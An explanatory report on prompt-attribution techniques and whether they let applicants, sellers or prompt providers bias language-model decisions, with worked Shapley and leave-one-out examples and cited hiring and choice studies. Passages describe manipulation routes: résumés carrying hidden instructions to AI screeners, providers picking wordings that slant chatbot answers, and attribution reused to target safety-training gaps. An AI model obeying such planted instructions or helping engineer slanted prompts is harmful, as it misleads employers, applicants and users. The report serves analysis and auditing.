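# Can tools that show which parts of a prompt drive an AI's answer be used to bias decisions?

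## What is prompt attribution, and why might it be misused?

Prompt attribution is a family of methods for measuring how much each part of a prompt contributes to a language model's output. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, and a part can be a word, a sentence, a section of a document or a line break. Developers use attribution to find out why a model gave a wrong answer, and auditors use it to check whether a model relies on things it should ignore. The same measurements could help someone word a résumé, a product listing or a question so that the answer favours them.

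Hiring is one example. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested how four language models assess résumés. For a backend software engineer's job, they prepared a résumé that documented exactly what the job required: three years of backend development, plus experience with web interfaces, SQL databases and automated testing. One model, MiniMax-M3, gave this résumé an average of 72.0 out of 100 over 20 runs. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed the evidence for three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they instead added three preferred ones, such as experience with the software-packaging tool Docker. The edits were small; one of the removed phrases was "wrote SQL queries".

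The simplest form of prompt attribution is to remove text and score again. Here, removing one group of phrases changed the score by 12.5 points, and removing another changed it by 9.2. Roy and colleagues also estimated the effect of each qualification separately. In 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, some required qualifications moved the score more than others.

An employer could use such a result to check its own screening. The score responded to relevant skills, which is reassuring, but when the researchers asked the same model for a plain pass or fail, it shortlisted every version in every run, including the one missing three required qualifications. An employer who knew this would hesitate to rely on the pass/fail answer.

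An auditor would change details that should make no difference. Roy and colleagues added surnames associated with different Indian caste groups and found no significant effect overall, though individual scores sometimes differed sharply. For example, when an IT résumé lacked two required qualifications, the model GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". An auditor can also vary many features at once. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), researchers had a Gemini model rate synthetic freelancer profiles from 0 to 10, then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic affected the rating.

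The applicant also has legitimate uses for the result. UK employers that automate such decisions must let candidates contest them and request a human review, as the law firm Blake Morgan explains in *When the computer says no*. A candidate who can show that the system overlooked a qualification has something specific to contest. An applicant who has used Docker but forgot to mention it can add it, which makes the résumé more accurate. But an applicant who has never used Docker can add the same words, and another can swap one honest phrase for another just because it scores better. The model receives only the text, so the score alone cannot distinguish these cases.

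### How a prompt becomes a decision

A screening prompt usually has more than one author. The employer or its software supplier writes the instructions and a template, a fixed text with gaps that software fills for each application with outside material such as the résumé. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a typical version. Its system message (a standing instruction that comes before the rest of the prompt) listed criteria such as skill match and relevant experience. The prompt also included the résumé and job description in a structured format and asked for a final score.

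Roy and colleagues describe a fuller prompt, which can contain screening rules and permissions as well as the job requirements. The screening rules determine how qualifications affect a candidate's progress, and the permissions state who may waive a requirement. The employer can also label the résumé as evidence with no authority over the rules, but the model has to interpret that label along with the rest of the text.

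The model processes all this as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. From the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software selects one, adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again. If x is the prompt and the answer has three tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

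so each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens that the model has already generated. A score of 72 comes about in this way. No separate formula adds up points for SQL and testing; the digits are a likely continuation of the text before them.

Details with no bearing on the question can therefore change the answer. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, calls this token noise. A later revision of the paper illustrates it with a choice between a $200 flight taking five hours and a $350 flight taking two. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, making it the more likely choice. Five blank lines lowered the same probability for Google's Gemma 4 12B from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi chose these two cases as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of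 how often an answer flips. Smaller changes were common, however. For three of the four models tested, extra line breaks changed the strength of the preference on all sixteen versions of the flight question. Repeating the same question would not reveal the problem, because the probabilities change only when the text does.

The model's output then has to reach somebody who can act on it. Roy and colleagues compare six forms:

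- a pass or fail;
- a grade from 1 to 5;
- a score from 0 to 100;
- a checklist that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear;
- a choice between two candidates;
- a ranking of four.

The form affects how much someone can gain by changing the wording. If the employer shortlists everyone who scores 75 or more, the added qualifications in the opening example would move the résumé from rejection to the shortlist. If the threshold were 60, the résumé would be shortlisted without them.

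People vary widely in how closely they check the output. On 31 March 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on automated recruitment that draws on evidence from more than 30 employers, according to Technology's Legal Edge, in *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The ICO's main finding, in *Recruitment rewired*, is that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement. According to Blake Morgan, many of them believed that AI only supported their staff's decisions, but in practice people did very little, particularly at the shortlisting stage.

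A human decision-maker may also follow the recommendation. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who received advice from a racially biased AI selected the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the advice, people selected candidates from the different groups at equal rates. The bias in that experiment came from the system, not from an applicant's wording, but the result suggests that someone who can influence the recommendation can often influence the decision.

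### What "attribution" refers to

Researchers use "attribution" for several different things. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, data attribution traces a model's behaviour to its training examples, and component attribution traces that behaviour to internal parts such as neurons. Prompt attribution is feature attribution applied to a prompt. It is unrelated to authorship attribution, which tries to identify who wrote a text.

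The three kinds of attribution share much of their mathematics, as Zhang and colleagues show, but they require different levels of access to the model. Measuring the effect of a training example by removing it requires training the model again, and studying a neuron requires access to the model's internal workings. To measure the effect of a phrase, it can be enough to delete the phrase and run the model again, which anyone with black-box access (the ability to send inputs and see outputs) can do. This is one reason misuse by outsiders is a more natural worry for prompt attribution than for the other two.

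*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) illustrates the procedure with a prompt about a jigsaw puzzle. The researchers divided the prompt into three components, removed each in turn, and sampled five answers each time. The full prompt had produced the answer 1 in all five samples. Removing the puzzle's size and the players' working speeds changed the answer in only one of five samples, a "flip rate" of 0.20. The component with the highest flip rate counts as the most influential. More elaborate methods, such as the Shapley value, average a component's effect over many versions of the prompt, because that effect often depends on which other components are present.

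Any such figure also depends on which output it is meant to explain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Much of the credit for making "noir" the likely next word belongs to "Le chien est", which the model has just written, but the part of the prompt that accounts for "noir" is "black". In a test on 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the credit for the next one, against 25% for the question it was answering. Nguyen warns against treating credit for the next word as a measure of which part of the prompt accounts for it. This mistake is easy to make in hiring. If a model writes a justification and then a score, the justification may receive much of the credit for the score, and an applicant could wrongly conclude that the résumé hardly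 mattered.

### Where the concern comes from

Methods designed for an honest purpose that can also serve a dishonest one pose what researchers call a dual-use problem. For language technology, *Thorny Roses* (2023) defines dual use as "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent". Because this definition requires malicious intent, it excludes an employer who does damage by misreading an attribution result and dropping a sound hiring criterion. It also excludes tools whose main purpose is harmful. Prompt attribution is plainly not one of those, so the remaining question is whether anyone could reuse it maliciously, and how successfully.

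Two papers raise this possibility about their own methods. Mohammadi first posted the flight paper in March 2024, presenting Shapley values as a way to explain language models' choices. The November 2024 version states that the resulting insight "can be leveraged to sway the LLM's decision-making process" and that token noise "can be exploited". Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, used attribution to diagnose why models' safety training fails on unusual spellings. They warn that the technique could be "repurposed in a reverse manner" to find the most influential tokens and guide large-scale targeted attacks, but add, "We do not investigate this direction."

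Both warnings are about what might be possible, and neither is a demonstration. They also concern different kinds of manipulation. Aswal and Jaiswal have in mind an attacker who wants a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Someone who wants to sway a choice, as in Mohammadi's remark, may only need a somewhat higher score from a model doing its ordinary job. The reasoning behind both warnings is easy to follow, since a list of phrases ranked by their effect on a score looks like a list of things to edit, but it is less clear whether the list works that way.

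### Who could misuse it

How someone could misuse attribution depends largely on which part of the prompt they control. Content suppliers are outsiders whose text enters the prompt: job applicants, sellers with a product listing, authors who submit a paper, litigants who file a document. They usually control only their own text, may never see the template, and often learn only whether they got through. Roy and colleagues note that some applicants have already tried a cruder method, embedding instructions to the AI screener in their résumés. An employer who finds such a hidden instruction can immediately object that it has no place in a résumé. Wording chosen using attribution would be harder to object to, because it would read like any other account of a candidate's experience.

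Prompt authors write the instructions, template or suggested wording around that material. They include the employer and any firm that offers ready-made prompts. *LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2024) covers three such businesses: chatbots that suggest questions to their users, services that rewrite a user's prompt to improve it, and online libraries of prompts for anyone to copy. A dishonest provider might want a chatbot to name a particular laptop brand more often. In the paper's scenario, the provider can test wordings on the model beforehand and recommend the one that suits it, as long as the wording arouses no suspicion. It does not retrain the model or add hidden instructions. The victim is the user, who sends the prompt believing it is neutral.

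Researchers also write prompts, and some now use language models in place of survey respondents, for example to estimate how customers would choose between two products. A researcher who tries several wordings and reports the one that gives the hoped-for result is doing what Mohammadi calls prompt hacking. This can happen without any intent to deceive. It then falls outside the definition of dual use, but it still misinforms the manager who reads the study. To prevent it, Mohammadi proposes that researchers write down, before the model answers, which prompt edits they will test and which of them should affect the answer.

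An employer can inspect what applicants send in, but this does nothing about a slanted template of its own. Nor does it help a shopper who has copied a prompt from a website. For both groups, the case for concern turns on the same three questions:

- Does attribution give a manipulator any uplift, meaning an advantage over what the same person could do without it? The prompt providers that Lin and colleagues describe can replace words with synonyms and compare the results, with no need to know how much each word contributes.
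- Do safeguards work? A screening system has to stay responsive to a candidate's qualifications, and those reach it as wording too.
- Does publishing the methods help or hurt overall? Auditors and rejected applicants can learn from the same papers as manipulators, so the answer depends on who gains more from them and on what each could already do.

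## How do the tools work out which parts of a prompt matter?

How much these tools would help someone bias decisions depends on what they measure and what someone needs to run them. Most of them compare the AI's outputs for altered versions of a prompt. Whoever runs the test has to decide what counts as a part, what to replace a missing part with, and which output to measure, and each of these choices affects the result.

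*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt that describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and leaves the model to fill in his hobbies. Deleting only "Palm" would leave a city that does not exist, and the model might react to that. Captum, the open-source library the paper presents, therefore lets users treat "Palm Coast" as one part and replace it with a real city such as Seattle. In the paper's test, the city contributed most to the model's suggestion of golf. The name "Dave" made golf more likely and cooking less likely, which an auditor might take as a sign of gender stereotyping.

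When the answer is a choice between A and B, a convenient output to measure is the log-odds:

f(x) = log [ p(A | x) / p(B | x) ]

Here x is the prompt and log is the natural logarithm. At log-odds of 0, the two answers are equally likely, and at 2.0 the model picks A about 88% of the time. Log-odds also make it easier to see changes when probabilities are near 0 or 1. When Mohammadi added blank lines to the flight question, the probability that Gemma 4 31B would choose the cheaper flight never rose above one in a thousand, but the log-odds varied by 5.19, the widest range of the four models.

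### Removing one part at a time

In an invented example, a shopping assistant chooses between products A and B, and three parts of its prompt affect the choice: A's price (P), A's label (L) and a cue (C), such as the word "only" before the price. Someone runs the model on all eight combinations of these parts and records the log-odds of choosing A.

| Parts present | Log-odds of choosing A |
|---|---|
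| None | 0 |
| P | 1.0 |
| L | 0.2 |
| C | 0 |
| P and L | 1.2 |
| P and C | 1.6 |
| L and C | 0.2 |
| P, L and C | 2.0 |

The leave-one-out effect of a part is the score of the complete prompt minus the score without that part. The effect is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 for the price, 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4 for the label, and 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 for the cue. This takes four runs, one for the complete prompt and one for each removal. Black-box access is enough if the output includes a score or probability, or if the tester can estimate one by repeating the question.

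The three effects add up to 3.0, although the whole prompt raised the log-odds by only 2.0, because leave-one-out counts joint effects more than once. The cue does nothing alone but adds 0.6 when the price is present. Removing either the cue or the price loses that 0.6, so leave-one-out counts it twice. A further 0.2 appears only when all three parts are present, so it is counted three times. Leave-one-out is still suitable for finding out what happens when one phrase is removed, but its numbers are misleading if read as shares of the result.

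Deletion can also leave an ungrammatical prompt. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid this by averaging over replacements. For each token in the prompt, they consider every token that could have stood in its place, weighted by how likely the model finds it given the surrounding text. The token's attribution is then

A = log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

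A large positive value means that knowing the actual token made the response much more likely. The calculation needs the model's probabilities for whole vocabularies of possible tokens. Shilpika and colleagues point out that these are easy to get when the model runs on the tester's own machine rather than behind a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

### Fitting a simpler model

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, tests many altered prompts and fits a simple equation to the results. Each part becomes a variable that equals 1 when the part is present and 0 when it is absent:

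score ≈ b₀ + b₁P + b₂L + b₃C

The fitted coefficients are the attributions. For the invented example, an ordinary regression on all eight combinations gives 1.35 for the price, 0.25 for the label and 0.35 for the cue, with b₀ at −0.2. The equation predicts 1.75 for the complete prompt, below the true value of 2.0, because a plain sum has no term for parts that strengthen each other. LIME usually gives more weight to versions close to the original prompt, which changes the coefficients. A variant called Kernel SHAP sets the weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

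Adding up the components' separate effects misses more in some cases than in others. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, asked two open models to complete "3+2=". Before the question, they placed up to ten worked examples, drawn from five correct and five wrong ones, and either one of seven short instructions or none. They ran all 8,192 possible prompts. The components' separate effects explained 72% of the variation in scores for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Since the regression covered every combination, most of the rest probably comes from components that changed one another's effects. Even on this easy problem, wrong examples hurt both models, and correct examples did not always help.

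Lauziere and colleagues used the probability of the token "5" as their score, which they could read because the models were open. They note that with a closed model, a tester would have to score the visible answer, for instance by marking it right or wrong or asking another model to grade it. LIME works with either kind of score, but a right-or-wrong mark carries less information about small changes.

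### Sharing the credit: Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Applied to a prompt, it starts with no parts present, adds them one at a time in some order, and credits each part with the change in score when it joins. It then averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

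Here n is the number of parts, and the sum runs over all n! orders. S is the set of parts already present when part i joins, and v(S) is the score with those parts present minus the score with none. Three parts can join in six orders:

| Order | Credit to P | Credit to L | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, L, C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| P, C, L | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| L, P, C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| L, C, P | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
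| C, P, L | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C, L, P | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.37 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The averages add up to 2.0, apart from rounding, because each row does. The cue's leave-one-out effect was 0.8, more than twice its Shapley value, because leave-one-out uses only the orders in which the cue joins last. In half of the orders, the cue joins before the price and adds nothing. The Shapley value splits the 0.6 that the price and cue produce together into 0.3 for each, while leave-one-out gives each the full 0.6.

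Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The values add up to the total. Parts that always contribute equally receive equal values. A part that never changes the score receives zero. If a score is the sum of two others, each part's value is the sum of its values for those two. These conditions make the division consistent, but a part's value does not predict how much the score will change if that part is deleted. Deleting the cue from the complete prompt lowers the log-odds by 0.8, which is not the value the rule gives it.

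With n parts there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a 49-word prompt has about 563 trillion. Testers therefore sample:

1. Put the parts in a random order.
2. Start with a prompt in which a placeholder stands for every part.
3. Restore the parts one by one in that order, and run the model after each step.
4. Credit each change in score to the part just restored.
5. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

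Accuracy improves with the square root of the number of orders. In a ten-part case small enough to solve exactly, Mohammadi found that the largest error fell from 0.21 log-odds with 100 orders to 0.071 with 1,000 and 0.025 with 10,000. Like leave-one-out, the method needs only inputs and scores, but it needs far more of them.

An average can also hide effects that point in opposite directions. Putting the two flight options on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 0.38 when it was the only edit, and lowered them by 0.38 when it came after nine others. The edit's Shapley value was −0.08. Mohammadi therefore reports each part's Shapley value, its leave-one-out effect, and its effect when added alone.

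### Removing words together

Leave-one-out overstates the importance of parts that need each other, and it can miss parts that duplicate each other. In *XPROMPT*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) give the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient." Removing either "doctor" or "patient" hardly changes the story, because the remaining word still suggests the missing one, so both get low scores. The researchers argue that "his" would get the top score, although the story is about the doctor and the patient.

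Their method, first called XPrompt and later JoPA, for joint prompt attribution, removes several tokens at once. The user chooses a number k, and the method looks for the k tokens whose joint removal lowers the probability of the original answer most:

maximise p(y | x) − p(y | x without the k chosen tokens)

where y is the model's original answer. A prompt of 100 tokens contains 161,700 sets of three, too many to try them all. JoPA therefore starts with a rough estimate of each token's importance, taken from the model's internal calculations, and removes the k tokens that rank highest. It then repeatedly swaps a removed token for one still in the prompt and keeps the swap if the original answer becomes less likely.

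Chang and colleagues tested this on two models from 2023. On a set of news articles, removing the three tokens that JoPA chose cut the probability of Llama 2's original answer to 60% of its former value. Removing three tokens chosen by their individual effects left it at 91%, and removing three at random left it at 94%. The advantage was much smaller with the other model, Vicuna, where the probability fell to 32% with JoPA's choices and 38% with tokens chosen by their individual effects. JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for the one-at-a-time tool.

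Even in the invented example, removing words together can rank them differently from removing them one at a time. If k is 2, removing the price and the label lowers the log-odds the most, from 2.0 to 0. Removing the price and the cue lowers them only to 0.2, although the cue had twice the label's leave-one-out effect, because the cue has nothing to strengthen once the price is gone. A user looking for the set of words that drove an answer could reasonably use a different method, and get a different list, from a user looking for a single word to edit.

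JoPA also needs more access than the methods above. Its starting estimate requires the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The search can run without that estimate, but Chang and colleagues found that it then settled on less influential tokens.

### Reading the model's internals

A model represents every token as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient methods calculate the gradient, which is how quickly the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. One backward pass, which runs through the network from output to input, calculates this for every token at once. The simplest version uses the size of the gradient as the token's attribution. Integrated gradients, a common alternative, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs.

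In Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, the influence of token t is

influence = ‖ vᵀJₜ ‖

Jₜ records how each number in the token's embedding affects the model's final internal state, and v selects the aspect of the output that the user wants to explain, such as the score of a particular next word, the overall spread of likely words, or the model's confidence. In one illustration, the method traced a small Llama model's prediction that a person was "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". An auditor could find such an association without testing alternative wordings.

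The backward pass, which requires access to the model's weights, took 0.027 seconds on one graphics card in their example, less than the 0.069 seconds for running the model forwards. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, but a writer can only delete or replace a word. Liu and colleagues therefore checked their scores by blanking out the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measuring how far the probability of the correct next word fell. The better of their methods beat the best older gradient method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, lost in one, and produced no clear winner in the other. This suggests the scores are a useful guide to what deletion will do, at least in models of one to four billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

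### Learning to predict the answer from the prompt

A recent approach trains a substitute for the target model to avoid querying it repeatedly. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, first collect many prompts and the target model's answers to them. They train a small network to tell genuine pairs from false ones, such as a prompt with someone else's answer or half a prompt with half of an unrelated answer. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a given sentence of the answer. Once trained, the system needs no further queries to the target model. It has 181 million parameters in total and runs on an ordinary machine.

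This method would suit someone who has past prompts and answers but little chance to ask for more. There is less evidence that it identifies real causes. In a test where Llama 3.1 8B wrote biographies from lists of facts, the stand-in's top sentence was among the top sentences in a leave-one-out test 58% of the time. On general questions to GPT-4o mini, its top sentence matched the leading choices of other language models 64% to 75% of the time. That agreement does not show that a sentence changed the answer, and Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. The method also relies on whole sentences that share meaning with the answer, so it probably has little to match when the answer is just "72".

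### What one audit found

Mohammadi's November 2026 revision gives an example of detailed attribution for a decision. It covers four open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download): Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, and two sizes of Gemma 4. Each model chose between two flights, two hotels or two smartphones, in sixteen questions per category that varied the price and one other attribute.

One test compared a $150 change in the price of a flight with ten harmless edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit on three quarters of the questions. The wording also changed the effect of the price. Raising flight A's price lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing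 it by 3.25 under the original wording and by 2.50 after all ten edits.

This compares token noise with something that ought to matter. The noise does not grow steadily with the size of the edit. Four invisible characters had made Muse Glimmer favour the cheaper flight, but adding a fifth brought the probability back to exactly 0.500.

A second test divided the credit for a single answer among all the words of the question. The flight prompt has 49 parts, of which four are the prices and travel times. An underscore stood in for each missing word. Mohammadi added up the sizes of the Shapley values, ignoring their signs, and calculated the fraction that belonged to those four parts:

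attribute share = Σ |φ| for prices and times ÷ Σ |φ| for all parts

The share was 11.2% for the flight question on which the invisible characters had changed Muse Glimmer's answer. The most influential part of the prompt was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer "A or B", with a Shapley value of −1.30. Across the sixteen flight questions, the median share was 8.6% for Muse Glimmer, 19.1% for Qwen, 26.3% for the smaller Gemma and 37.7% for the larger Gemma. Results were similar for hotels and smartphones, and no median exceeded 40.1%.

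If all 49 parts received equal credit, four of them would receive 8.2% in total, so a low share for the attributes partly reflects how few there were. The rest of the credit is not just noise, because the model could not answer without being told what the options were. All four models also used the attributes competently. On the ten flight questions where one flight was better on at least one attribute and no worse on the other, every model chose the better flight each time, with a probability above 0.9.

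The choice of method matters as much with real data as in the invented example. Removing any one price or travel time from Muse Glimmer's complete prompt moved the log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31, but the Shapley values of those four parts were only 0.03 to 0.37 in size. Many of the prompts used to calculate a Shapley value are mostly underscores, and a lone "$350" means little in them. A ranking by leave-one-out effect would put the word "or" in the answer instruction first, "2 hours" second and the letter "B" third.

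Grouping changes the picture again. Mohammadi repeated the test for Qwen on the same sixteen flight prompts with different divisions into parts:

| How the prompt is divided | Parts | Median attribute share |
|---|---|---|
| Every word separate | 49 | 19.1% |
| Ten phrases, with each value joined to the words around it | 10 | 40.8% |
| Four values, with everything else as one part | 5 | 64.7% |

Qwen gave the same answers to the complete prompts in all three cases. A phrase such as "costs $200" gets the credit for "costs" as well as for the price. When all the other words are treated as one part, their pushes towards A and towards B can cancel out, which shrinks their combined credit. In the invented example, which shows the first effect, the price alone gets 1.37 of the 2.0, or 68%, while the price and cue treated as one part get 1.7, or 85%. By contrast, replacing the underscores with blanks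 or random tokens, or using probabilities instead of log-odds, kept Qwen's median between 16.4% and 24.6%.

A statement that price accounted for a fifth of a decision means little without knowing how the prompt was divided into parts. A vendor could misuse this by choosing a division that makes the decision from a biased prompt appear to depend on the right things, without changing the prompt.

A more practical limitation for a seller who wants to be chosen is that the ranking includes words the seller can't change. An airline can change its fare or description, but the letter "B" and the word "or" belong to the instruction on how to answer, which the prompt author writes. A high rank also doesn't show whether replacing a word would make the assistant more or less likely to choose the seller's option. Mohammadi found that even a standard price cue worked in some wordings and backfired in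 others.

### What it costs, and what outsiders can run

The price of an answer depends on how finely someone divides the prompt. For one question, Mohammadi gives these upper limits on the number of prompts the model must process:

| Test | Parts | Model evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| One edit, with and without | 1 | 2 |
| Four values and everything else | 5 | 32 |
| Ten phrases | 10 | 1,024 |
| Ten wording edits and a price change | 11 | 2,048 |
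| Every word, with 1,000 random orders | 49 | 50,000 |

The study processed about 25.5 million prompts in total. This is feasible on one's own hardware when the questions are short and the answers are one letter. A prompt containing a two-page résumé takes longer to process because it has many more words than a flight question.

These counts also assume that one evaluation reveals an exact probability, which closed models often don't provide. Some return no probabilities, as Mohammadi notes, and others return them only for the few most likely tokens, which may not include both answers. A tester then has to ask the same question repeatedly and count the replies. By the standard statistical formula, it takes about 450 replies to each version to detect a shift of about nine percentage points, the size that four invisible characters produced. The test in the table that needed the fewest evaluations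 would then need about 900 instead of two. Detecting larger effects takes far fewer replies, as does asking for a score from 0 to 100, which carries more information than a single letter.

Asking a closed model for a fixed answer format can make its replies easier to count, but the request adds tokens to the prompt, which changes what the tester is measuring. Models that reason before answering add another source of variation, so the tester would have to average over many chains of reasoning. Mohammadi switched reasoning off, or to its lowest setting for Muse Glimmer, so that the first token was the answer.

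Black-box access therefore rules out gradient methods and JoPA in its published form, and a word-by-word Shapley profile takes a large number of queries. Leave-one-out and a regression on a handful of phrases remain practical. An employer or software supplier who writes the prompt has more options, because they know the template and may be able to choose an open model. Most content suppliers cannot freely query the real system. They can run any of these methods on a public model with their own template, but the results describe that model and that template. Mohammadi's ten small edits changed the effect of a $150 price difference by almost a quarter, and an applicant's guess at an employer's screening prompt is likely to differ from the real prompt in more than ten places.

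## Does knowing what mattered tell you what to change?

A ranking of the most influential words is an unreliable guide to what to write instead. An attribution score measures how much a part of the prompt contributed to one answer. Someone planning an edit needs to know how the model would respond to the new words, and most attribution methods never run the model on them.

The invented shopping assistant's eight scores give the cue word "only" a Shapley value of 0.37 and a leave-one-out effect of 0.8. Suppose the seller wants to replace "only" with "just". Two assistants could produce the same eight scores, and therefore identical attributions, but respond to the new prompt with log-odds of 2.3 and 1.4. The edit would help the seller with the first assistant and hurt the seller with the second.

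A positive score can mislead even when the edit only adds more of the same thing. Suppose a résumé's score depends on how many times, m, it mentions a skill:

score = 6m − m²

The score is 8 with four mentions and 0 with none, so any method whose attributions add up to the total must assign +8 to the mentions. If an applicant responded by adding a fifth mention, the score would fall to 5.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, and which give a feature that doesn't interact with others the credit it would get alone. Shapley-based methods and integrated gradients have both properties. For any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart, such as a score that rises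 with a feature and one that falls, there is a model with each behaviour, and both receive the same attribution. If a test based on the attribution recognises every falling model at least 70% of the time, it will be right about some rising models at most 30% of the time, which is no better than guessing "falling" at random 70% of the time.

This is a worst case over all the models a flexible architecture could represent, and the methods might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small networks on five sets of tabular data, including credit approvals, and three sets of images. They tested how well each method predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, which is what a rejected loan applicant wants to know. Shapley values and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME did much better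 on some of the tabular data, but no method beat guessing on the images. None of the networks was a language model, so these experiments can't show how large the problem is for prompts.

Mohammadi gave a similar warning about prompts in the November 2024 version of the flight paper, then titled *Explaining Large Language Models Decisions Using Shapley Values*, writing that Shapley values "by their nature, are not predictive or causal". Replacing a token with a positive value won't necessarily lower the probability, so a researcher has to analyse the modified prompt to find out. "Not causal" goes slightly too far, since a Shapley value is an average of changes that the tester produced by adding a part, but no single edit has to produce that average change. In the same version, Mohammadi also reports that small rephrasings based on the values significantly changed models' choices, so the values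 can evidently help a tester find edits worth trying, even if they can't guarantee the result.

They can also miss an edit that matters. In the 2026 revision, Mohammadi put a description of the respondent before the flight question. Without one, Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 0.915. Adding "You are a consumer." lowered this to 0.562, yet the sentence received only 1.0% of the credit, so a reader of the word-by-word profile would have had little reason to suspect it. The sentence mainly changed how the model responded to everything else. The prices and travel times received 33.5% of the credit for the question, up from 21.2%.

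### When a cue pushes the wrong way

Putting "only" before a price is a familiar way to make it look low. Mohammadi tested whether the word would make Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the $200 flight over the faster $350 one. Mohammadi created 1,024 wordings of the question by making or omitting each of ten harmless edits, then added "only" to all of them. The probability of choosing the cheaper flight fell in 429 wordings, stayed the same in 248 and rose in 347.

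So the cue backfired in 42% of the wordings and worked in 34%. An airline that saw it work in one test would have little reason to expect it to work in other wordings. The ten edits include changes to the option labels and the answer instruction, which an airline neither controls nor sees. Whoever writes the prompt can see them and could pick a wording in which the cue works. The test covers only one model and one question, on which four invisible characters had already flipped the answer. The counts also don't show how large each change was.

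Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked models to choose between two options under three conditions: with no cue, with a cue favouring the first option, and with the same cue favouring the second. This design separates a model's existing preference from its response to the cue. It also reveals cues that backfire by moving the choice away from the option they favour.

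The researchers used DeepSeek, Grok, Llama and Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Six of the seven kinds of cue were single sentences: an emotional appeal, a survey result, the user's own preference, a vague rumour about what people prefer, a claim about what a thoughtful assistant would do, and a statement that the model belonged to one of the groups. The seventh, few-shot examples, showed three earlier choices that favoured one group.

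They applied the cues to three sets of questions. In a moral triage task, the model chooses which of two groups to save, and the groups differ in size and in one characteristic such as age or nationality. BBQ is an existing test of social stereotypes, and the researchers removed its "unknown" answer to force a choice. DailyDilemmas describes everyday moral conflicts, and there the cues favoured a value behind one of the options instead of a group of people.

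| Questions | Average shift from a cue (percentage points) | Average shift from rerunning the same prompt | Significant effects that backfired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral triage | 15.0 | 1.1 | 17.7% |
| BBQ | 17.7 | 1.7 | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 | 2.5 | 0.2% |

The shifts are far larger than the random variation between runs. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose one age group 47% of the time without an added sentence, and 2% or 95% of the time with one, depending on which group the sentence favoured.

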